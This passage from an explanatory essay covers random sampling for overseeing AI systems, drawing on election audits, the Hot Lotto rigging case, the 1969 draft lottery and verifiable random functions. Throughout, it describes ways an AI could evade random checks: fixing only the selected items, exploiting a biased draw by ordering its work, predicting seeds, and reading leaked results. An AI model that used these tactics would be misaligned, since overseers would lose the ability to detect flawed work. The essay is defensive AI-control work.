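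The rule needs to cover accidents too, such as a die that rolls off the table or a program that crashes. Otherwise somebody has to decide what to do after seeing part of the result. The Colorado rule leaves one such opening by letting the Secretary of State change any audit requirement by order. That power may be useful in an emergency, but an AI that could influence whoever holds it would not need to influence the dice.

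### Making the work final and drawing once

Colorado counties store the scanned ballots in sealed containers and document who has custody of them. They also hash the voting system's record of each ballot and upload it with the manifest. By the time of the draw, changing a vote would mean breaking a seal or producing a file that no longer matched its hash. Overseers can similarly make an AI's work final by copying it to a machine the AI cannot reach.

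Suppose an AI has produced 1,000 pieces of work, of which 50 are flawed, and people will check 60 at random. On average, three of the 60 will be flawed. If the AI can still edit its work when it learns which pieces people have selected, it can pass the audit by repairing only those three, leaving the other 47 flawed pieces as they are.

On the thirteenth day, Colorado officials hold a public meeting, which they must announce at least a week ahead. They randomly choose members of the public to take turns rolling a ten-sided die until the results, read in order, form a seed of at least 20 digits. Staff roll the die only if nobody from the public attends. Officials publish the seed immediately. In November 2025 it was 54023377576816319259, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025).

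Georgia holds a similar ceremony for its election audits. At a public meeting in May 2026, 20 participants each rolled one die (Homan, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, 2026). In November, randomly picked state employees rolled the dice for a record 20 audits (WSB-TV, *Georgia election 2026*, 2026).

Twenty digits give about 66 bits, which is enough because the seed only has to be unpredictable until the roll. A secret seed that had to withstand years of searching should be longer. Rolling at a scheduled time in front of an audience also makes it hard to discard an unwelcome result and quietly draw again. Overseers who use a beacon can get the same protection by announcing in advance which pulse they will use.

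A deterministic generator based on the hash function SHA-256 then expands the seed and picks ballots from the manifest. Officials publish the selection the same day. The state's selection software is open source, so anyone with the seed and the manifest can repeat the calculation.

Ballots do not change after the draw, but an AI keeps working. If overseers publish a seed on Monday and use it to select from Tuesday's work, the AI can compute the selection before it starts. Overseers therefore need to make a new draw after each batch is finished.

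### Converting the number

Random number generators usually supply whole bytes, and a byte can take 256 values, from 0 to 255. A programmer who needs a number from 0 to 99 might divide the byte by 100 and keep the remainder. Because 256 is not a multiple of 100, each remainder from 0 to 55 comes from three bytes (3, 103 and 203 all leave 3), while each from 56 to 99 comes from only two.

| Rule for ordering a check | Remainder of any byte | Remainder after discarding bytes of 200 and over |
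|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 15 of 256 bytes, or 5.86% | 10 of 200 bytes, or 5% |
| 95 or above | 10 of 256 bytes, or 3.91% | 10 of 200 bytes, or 5% |

Two rules that look equivalent therefore differ by half in how often they order a check. The programmer can correct this by discarding any byte of 200 or more and taking another. *Random numbers for Diffie-Hellman*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, gives the general formula. To draw one of k equally likely numbers from n random bits, discard every value from

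B = k × ⌊2^n / k⌋

upwards, where the brackets mean rounding down. For n = 8 and k = 100, B is 100 × 2 = 200.

Discarding a byte is a kind of redraw, but it is harmless because it follows a fixed rule and nobody can use it to avoid an unwelcome result. The program discards 22% of bytes, so a draw uses 1.28 bytes on average. The program also needs to handle a source that gets stuck on a high value, because otherwise it would wait forever for a usable byte. With a working source, ten discarded bytes in a row would occur about once in four million draws, so the program could treat such a run as a fault and order a check.

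Starting from a longer number also works. With 32 bits instead of eight, taking the remainder changes the probability of either 5% check by less than one in a billion.

Kudelski Security (2020) warns that one biased bit in a 256-bit secret value can break some cryptographic schemes. Safety draws are usually less fragile, but an AI that controlled the order of the list could exploit a biased draw. Suppose a random byte is divided by 100 and the remainder picks which of 100 cases to check. Each of the first 56 cases then has a 1.17% chance of being checked, and each of the others has a 0.78% chance. An AI could put its worst work in the last 44 positions, where the chance of a check is a third lower.

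A random number with too few bits can prevent a check from ever happening. Christiano's suggested rate of 0.001% is one case in 100,000, but a 16-bit number only goes up to 65,535. A program that consults a person when the number is 99,999 will therefore never consult anyone, while one that does so when the number is 0 will consult them about 1.5 times as often as intended.

### Carrying out the decision and recording it

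In Colorado, audit board members from at least two parties retrieve each selected ballot or watch staff do so. They confirm that the seals match the custody log, then report how the voter marked the ballot. Officials compare that report with the voting system's record and select more ballots if the evidence is still too weak. The board signs a report that includes every discrepancy and an image of the ballot. Verified Voting explains that counties must then correct their preliminary results if the Secretary of State directs them to.

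The state has audited every election this way since 2017 and, according to Yellow Scene (2026), has never found a discrepancy caused by a voting system malfunction.

An AI that cannot affect the draw could still affect the check if this stage has no safeguards. It might give the reviewer a corrected file instead of the original, or intercept the message that starts the review. Reviewers should fetch the selected work from the locked copy, and a separate program should compare the number of checks ordered with the number completed. With a counterfactual oracle, a single signal should both hide the answer and switch on the reward, so that the AI cannot reverse one without the other.

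The record should contain the list, the rule, the raw random number, the resulting decision and proof that it was carried out. It should include unchecked cases as well as checked ones, because later reviewers cannot otherwise tell whether the selection was fair. The AI must not be able to alter the record or, preferably, the equipment.

### The Hot Lotto fraud

Eddie Tipton wrote the software for several American state lotteries and rigged them, even though they had a physical source of randomness and outside reviews of the software. He was security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran games such as Hot Lotto and built draw machines for its members. Forgrave's *The man who cracked the lottery* explains that the machines were supposed to take a reading from a Geiger counter, which measures radiation, and use it to seed the Mersenne Twister generator, which then produced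 the winning numbers.

Tipton altered the program so that on certain days it ignored the Geiger counter and used a seed he could predict. For the Hot Lotto draw of 29 December 2010, this reduced the possible combinations from 10,939,383 to a few hundred, all of which he could list in advance.

He could do this because he held several roles that different people should have held. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) records that he wrote the software, helped deliver the machines and sometimes had remote access to maintain them. The altered file on Wisconsin's machines was not the one that the association had submitted for outside verification. An accomplice, Robert Rhodes, told investigators that Tipton had said the two files had the same size and checksum, so comparing those would not have revealed the change.

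The code was installed after a security firm had audited the machine, according to an investigator's affidavit cited in ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge, charged with rigging*. Schneier (2016), in *Hacking Lottery Machines*, also notes this and adds that the program misbehaved only on certain days. Tests on any other day would have found nothing.

The fraud came to light through attempts to claim the $16.5 million Hot Lotto prize. The prize had gone unclaimed for almost a year when a Canadian lawyer telephoned with the correct serial number but described clothes that did not match the shop's video of the buyer. Later, less than two hours before the deadline, a law firm presented the ticket on behalf of a trust linked to a company in Belize. Iowa requires winners to identify themselves, so the claim made officials suspicious, and the state opened an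 investigation.

The investigation made little progress until October 2014, when investigators released the video and lottery employees recognised Tipton's voice. A jury convicted him in July 2015, although the prosecutors' theory of how he had rigged the draw later proved wrong. A telephone tip about an earlier win by Tipton's brother led investigators to look for other suspicious tickets, and they found a 2007 Wisconsin jackpot that Rhodes had claimed.

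Wisconsin had retired the machines from that draw in 2013 but kept them in locked storage. An analyst compared the installed file with the reviewed version and found the alteration. When he recreated the conditions of four past draws on the original machines, they produced the same winning numbers. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 to a scheme involving seven tickets in five states. CNNMoney's *Ex-lottery worker who rigged winnings gets 25 years in prison* (2017) reports that he agreed to repay about $2.2 million.

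The first rigged draw took place in November 2005. Investigators found the code more than ten years later, and only because Tipton needed people to collect the prizes. An AI that rigged a draw to avoid a check would have no prize to collect, so its overseers could not count on a similar clue.

Separating Tipton's roles can make such a fraud harder. One person or system writes the draw software, another reviews it, and a third installs the reviewed version and checks its cryptographic hash before every draw. None of them should be the AI under oversight, since AI agents have already exceeded the access their developers intended. A public method like Colorado's adds protection, because if someone altered the selection software, its output would no longer match what others calculated from the dice and the manifest. The lottery machines' seeds were not public, so nobody could repeat the calculation.

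### When the AI may learn the result

Colorado can publish its seed immediately because the ballots are already final. Some oversight schemes need to keep the draw's result from the AI for much longer.

| Scheme | When the AI may learn the result | What could happen if it learned earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks of finished work | Once the work is final | It repairs only the selected items |
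| Counterfactual oracle | Once its answer is final | It has no reason to be accurate when people will read the answer |
| Wristband robot with adjusted bar rewards | Never, while it can still serve the visitor | It serves underage visitors whom nobody checked |
| Two low-impact AIs | Neither may learn whether the other started | Its behaviour becomes undefined |

A counterfactual oracle's answer must stay hidden for longer than the result of the draw. Everyone may know that an erasure has occurred, but if the erased forecast leaks before the outcome is settled, it can still influence that outcome. The overseers therefore have to protect the stored answer from their own staff as well as from outsiders.

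A hidden result can also leak through its effects. If checking a visitor's ID takes half a minute, the robot at the bar may notice who arrives late. The venue could prevent this by having every visitor wait the same amount of time in a room the robot cannot see.

Programmers can create a leak by using one random number for two decisions. Suppose a number from 0 to 99 assigns each case to reviewer A if it is below 50 and to reviewer B otherwise, and the same number orders a check if it is below 5. An AI that sees reviewer B's name on a case knows that no check will follow. If it sees reviewer A's name, the chance of a check is 10%. Separate random numbers for the two decisions would keep the chance at 5% whichever reviewer is assigned.

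Secrecy makes it harder to prove that the draw was fair. A commitment solves this if the overseers can open it after the AI has acted. If the AI must never learn the result, they can never open it publicly, and outsiders have to rely on an auditor who inspects the record privately.

### Several draws at once

A safety draw that works on its own can fail when another scheme runs alongside it. This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is erased. If E₁ and E₂ are the erasures of the two answers, users want 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F when nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle is graded whenever E₁ happens, so its best answer is 𝔼(F | E₁), which includes the effect of people reading the second answer.

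In the example of the 26 companies, a published forecast of 6 raised one company's profit from 6 to 7.8. If the first oracle predicts that people will usually read such a forecast from the second, its own forecast will be about 7.8 instead of 6.

A participant in an online discussion of these oracles argued that separate organisations could cause the same problem without knowing about each other. Each organisation would hide its own oracle's answers at random, but the other organisations' answers would usually remain public. The oracles would therefore learn from outcomes that other oracles had influenced.

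Suppose the company example has two oracles, each with 1% of its answers erased independently of the other's. When one answer is hidden, the other affects profits by the same formula as before. Both oracles start by forecasting 6. After successive rounds of grading, they forecast about 7.8, 8.8 and 9.5, and they eventually settle near 10.4. An oracle graded on its own published answers would settle at 10.5, so the separate erasures prevent almost none of the self-confirmation. In practice, the seriousness of this problem depends on how strongly people react to the forecasts.

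If both organisations erased their answers to the same question at the same time, the oracles would go back to forecasting 6. They could coordinate by using the same beacon pulse and the same rule for interpreting it, provided that both answers were final before the pulse appeared. Within a single organisation, Armstrong and O'Rourke's design already allows one erasure to cover several questions, with the reward

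R = I_E × (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(F_m, o_m)).

A single shared draw suits related questions, such as the profits of a company and its main supplier. With separate draws, a published forecast for the supplier could affect the company even if the company's own forecast was hidden.

Running oracles one at a time prevents a different kind of interaction. Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its users consider safe. Users who trust any message of up to five bits might be tempted to get a ten-bit answer by asking two oracles for half each. There are only 32 five-bit messages but 1,024 pairs of them, and some pairs might be dangerous even though each message is safe. The users should therefore grade the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second, so that the two have no shared reward to work towards.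 They can do this only if they can judge the first half of the answer by itself.

A shared erasure also has drawbacks. When the draw hides the answers, nobody receives a forecast from any participating oracle, and an AI that learned or influenced the draw would compromise every scheme that relied on it.

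## Checking afterwards whether the draws were fair

An auditor can check past draws by recomputing each one from the records, or by counting the results and comparing them with the promised odds. Recomputing can expose a single altered result, but it does not establish that the numbers used in the draw were random. Counting can reveal a bias even when nobody knows its cause, but it usually takes thousands of draws.

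### Recomputing a draw

Recomputing a draw requires records that nobody could have changed unnoticed. In a signed log, the operator signs each entry and links it to the previous one with a hash, as the NIST beacon does with its pulses. A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show them to different auditors. The auditors can detect this by comparing the latest hashes they have received. Signing also does not prevent the operator from recording a false entry.

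Overseers who draw from a secret seed can commit to it beforehand and reveal it afterwards. But anyone who learns the seed can compute every draw made from it, including those the overseers still want to hide. A verifiable random function (VRF) lets the overseers prove one result at a time. They hold a secret key and publish a matching public key. For any input, such as a case number, the secret key produces an output that looks random to everyone else and a proof that the output is correct. Publishing the proof for case 17 does not help an AI predict the output for case 18.

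*RFC 9381* (Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues), an informational document from the Internet Research Task Force, specifies one VRF based on RSA and another based on elliptic curves. The RSA version is easier to follow. Its public key consists of n, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. The secret key is another exponent, d, which reverses the effect of e. A real n has 600 digits or more, but n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7 are enough to show the method.

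To draw for case 17, the overseers hash the case number together with n to get a number below n, say 5. They raise 5 to the power d and divide by n. The remainder is 14, and this is the proof. A hash of the proof is the output, which decides whether people check the case. An auditor who receives the case number and the proof then does the following:

1. Confirm that the proof is a number below n.
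2. Raise the proof to the power e and divide by n. Here 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5.
3. Hash the case number together with n, as the overseers did, which also gives 5.
4. Compare the two numbers and reject the proof if they differ.
5. Hash the proof to get the output, and apply the published rule, such as "check the case if the remainder after division by 100 is below 5".

### What the proof assumes about the key holder

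The auditor's calculation assumes that the key holder generated the key properly. With n = 77 and e = 3, for example, the numbers 2, 46 and 57 all leave a remainder of 8 when cubed and divided by n. If a case number hashed to 8, the key holder would have three valid proofs and could pick the one with the most convenient output. Goldberg and colleagues therefore forbid the RSA version where the key holder might cheat in this way. The elliptic-curve version allows only one output per input even if the key holder chose the key to cheat, provided the auditor takes the curve from a trusted source, such as the published specification, not from the key holder.

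A unique output can still be predictable. The key holder can compute every output in advance, and so can anyone who steals the key or guesses it because a poor random number generator produced it. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) warns that the key holder may collude with whoever chooses the inputs, and that someone who can influence the input may try many and submit the one that gives the output they prefer. If the input were the text of an answer, an AI that had the key could reword the answer until the output no longer selected it for a check.

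Overseers can avoid this by combining the case number with a beacon pulse that is published only after the key and the AI's work are final. The elliptic-curve output is then unpredictable until the pulse is published, no matter how the key holder made the key, provided the public key passes a suitable check.

A key holder might also publish only the proofs that suit it. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) describes a stricter kind of VRF, introduced by Giunta and Stewart. With this kind, someone who controls several keys and selectively withholds outputs still cannot bias the joint distribution of the outputs on random inputs. Overseers would still need a rule for missing proofs, such as always running the check in those cases.

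Even a complete and valid record does not rule out other, unpublished attempts. When a remote quantum computer makes the draw, a later reader of the record cannot tell whether the computer answered in time or how many times someone ran the test. Yeoh and colleagues propose deriving the computer's task from the newest block of a blockchain and requiring the answer to appear on the chain before a deadline. The verifier must use the first record published after a time fixed in advance. Otherwise someone could run several draws in parallel, all of which would pass every test, and choose the one they liked best.

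### Counting the results

Counting final decisions covers the whole path from the source to the check, including code that tests on the source's raw output never reach. How many draws an auditor needs depends on the size of the bias. Suppose the overseers promised to check 5% of answers, but the true rate is 4%. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is really 5%, and wants a 90% chance of an alarm if it is 4%. The number of draws required is

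n = (1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 1.282 × √(0.04 × 0.96))² / (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 3,700.

The square roots measure how much a single draw varies at each rate. In a bell curve, 5% of the area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and 10% lies more than 1.282 above it. In 3,700 draws, the auditor would expect 185 checks at the promised rate and 148 at the lower one, and should raise an alarm at 163 or fewer.

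| Promised rate | Actual rate | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 500 |
| 5% | 4% | 3,700 |
| 5% | 4.9% | 400,000 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 19,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.0008% | 19 million |

These figures apply when the auditor is testing only for too few checks. Testing for deviations in both directions, as a counterfactual oracle might require, raises the 3,700 figure to about 4,600. Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. An auditor who ran it on a fresh batch every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year of fair draws.

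Counting is almost useless for detecting rare, targeted interference. Suppose an AI can prevent any check but does so for only one answer in 10,000. The overall rate of checks falls from 5% to 4.9995%, and detecting the difference with the same confidence would take about 16 billion draws. At a million draws a day, this would take 45 years, and the AI would have protected about 1.6 million answers from checks in that time.

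The auditor can do much better by guessing which answers the AI would protect. If the AI prevented every check on one type of answer, 59 answers of that type would be enough to raise suspicion, because a fair 5% draw would have less than a 5% chance of missing them all. But the auditor has to choose the types before looking at the results, because among 100 types, about five would fail a test this strict by luck alone.

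### The 1969 draft lottery

The 1969 US draft lottery shows how much the choice of comparison matters. On 1 December that year, the government drew birthdays to decide the order in which it would call young men for military service during the Vietnam War. According to the Selective Service System's *Vietnam Lotteries*, officials put 366 capsules, one for each possible birthday, into a glass container and drew them by hand in front of radio, film and television crews. The first capsule contained 14 September, so men born on that date received number 1. The government eventually called men with numbers up to 195.

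The trouble began before the broadcast, when officials mixed the capsules unevenly. *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) reproduces an account that the official in charge confirmed as basically correct. Over the preceding weekend, two officials filled the capsules one month at a time while a magazine editor watched. They put the January capsules in a wooden box and pushed them to one side with a cardboard divider. They then poured the February capsules into the empty side, used the divider to push them into the January ones, and did the same for each later month. The January capsules therefore went through this mixing 11 times and the December capsules only once.

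An official shook the box several times and carried it up three flights of stairs. On the day of the draw, they brought it back down and poured the capsules into the bowl in public view, but nobody stirred them. The people drawing mostly took capsules from the top.

Within weeks, outsiders noticed that birthdays late in the year had received low numbers. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that the first 100 dates included 15 from December and six from January, whereas a fair draw would average eight or nine from each month. Rosenbaum (1970), in *Statisticians charge draft lottery was not random*, reported that the average number was above the expected 183.5 in each of the first six months and below it in each of the last six. Johnson, Dawes and Conley (2019), in *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?*, list the monthly averages from Fienberg's analysis, which were 201.2 in January and 225.8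 in March but 121.5 in December.

Each number from 1 to 366 came up exactly once, so counting the numbers would not have revealed the bias, which was in how they were matched to dates. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, calculates a correlation of −0.226 between a date's position in the year and its draft number. The correlation would be 1 if the numbers followed the calendar exactly. In a fair draw of 366 dates, it varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and a value this far from 0 would occur about once in 60,000 draws.

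Other tests give weaker evidence. When Starr divided the year and the draft numbers in half, 109 of the 183 later dates had low numbers, compared with 74 of the 183 earlier dates. A fair draw would produce an imbalance this large less than once in 2,000 times. LibreTexts' *The Vietnam War Draft Lottery* describes an analysis by Fienberg that divided the year and the draft numbers into thirds, where the corresponding probability was about 2%. An auditor who had used only that test might have attributed the result to chance.

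In smaller draws, luck could plausibly explain a lopsided result. On the same day, officials also drew the letters of the alphabet to rank men who shared a birthday, and only three of the first 13 letters came from the first half of the alphabet. A fair draw would be at least this lopsided, in either direction, about one time in 60, so the result alone does not settle whether someone mixed the letters badly.

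The statistician John Tukey wrote in testimony he prepared for a Senate hearing but apparently never delivered: "Randomness does not lie in the appearance of a single result." One has to understand the process that produced the result.

The government did not repeat the draw. Johnson and colleagues found that a White House memo had described the problem by 13 December, and that President Nixon was "disturbed" when he learned of it later that month. But in early January, a White House official told Rosenbaum that claims of bias were "purely speculative".

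The officials could also have learned from the 1940 draft lottery. Fienberg recounts that its organizers poured 9,000 numbered capsules into a bowl in batches of about 100, roughly in order, and stirred them with a small paddle that witnesses said could not reach deep enough. No number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10^41 in a fair draw. The poor mixing did less harm in 1940 because local draft boards had shuffled the men's cards before numbering them.

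### How the 1970 draw was different

For the next draw, on 1 July 1970, officials consulted Tukey and randomized the order at several stages. On his advice, they tested the two transparent drums before loading them, using equal numbers of black and white capsules to see how long mixing took. The National Bureau of Standards prepared 25 random orderings of the dates and 25 of the numbers from 1 to 365, and officials picked from sealed envelopes to decide how to load the capsules. They put the dates in one drum and the numbers in the other, then drew one capsule from each to match a date with a number.

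When dates and numbers are drawn from separate drums, only one drum needs to be thoroughly mixed. If the numbers come out in random order, independently of the dates, every date has the same chance of getting each number, even if the dates come out in calendar order. This helped because one drum's mechanism broke down, and the drum turned for half an hour instead of the planned hour. Starr found no sign of bias in the result. Low numbers went to 88 of the 183 later dates and 94 of the 182 earlier ones.

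The cameras recorded the 1969 draw accurately, but they could not show that the capsules in the bowl were still largely in calendar order. Nobody could recompute the draw either, because nobody had recorded where each capsule lay. Outsiders found the bias because the full results were public and the calendar was an obvious comparison. Overseers can similarly test whether an answer's position in the list, its length or the time of day correlates with whether people checked it.

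### Which faults each check can find

| Fault | Recomputing every draw | Counting and correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a recorded result | Found, even if it happens once | Found only if it happens often |
| Someone changes the list after the draw | Found if the list's hash was already public | Usually missed |
| Someone makes several draws and publishes the best | Found only if the rules fixed which draw counts | Found only if it happens often |
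| Bias in the source or the conversion rule | Missed | Found with enough draws |
| Poor mixing of capsules | Missed | Found if the bias follows a pattern that someone tests for |
| Interference with the source in one case out of 10,000 | Missed | Missed |
| A predictable seed | Missed | Missed |
| The AI learns the results early | Missed | Missed |

Recomputing a draw from its seed won't reveal that the seed was predictable, because the calculation from that seed is still correct. In the Hot Lotto case, for example, the rigged machines reproduced the winning numbers.

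An AI that can predict the draws does not have to change them, so the records are accurate and the frequencies are normal. The evidence is in the AI's work, because the unchecked answers may be worse than the checked ones. To find that difference, overseers would have to examine some of the unchecked answers too, and choose them with a source the AI cannot predict.
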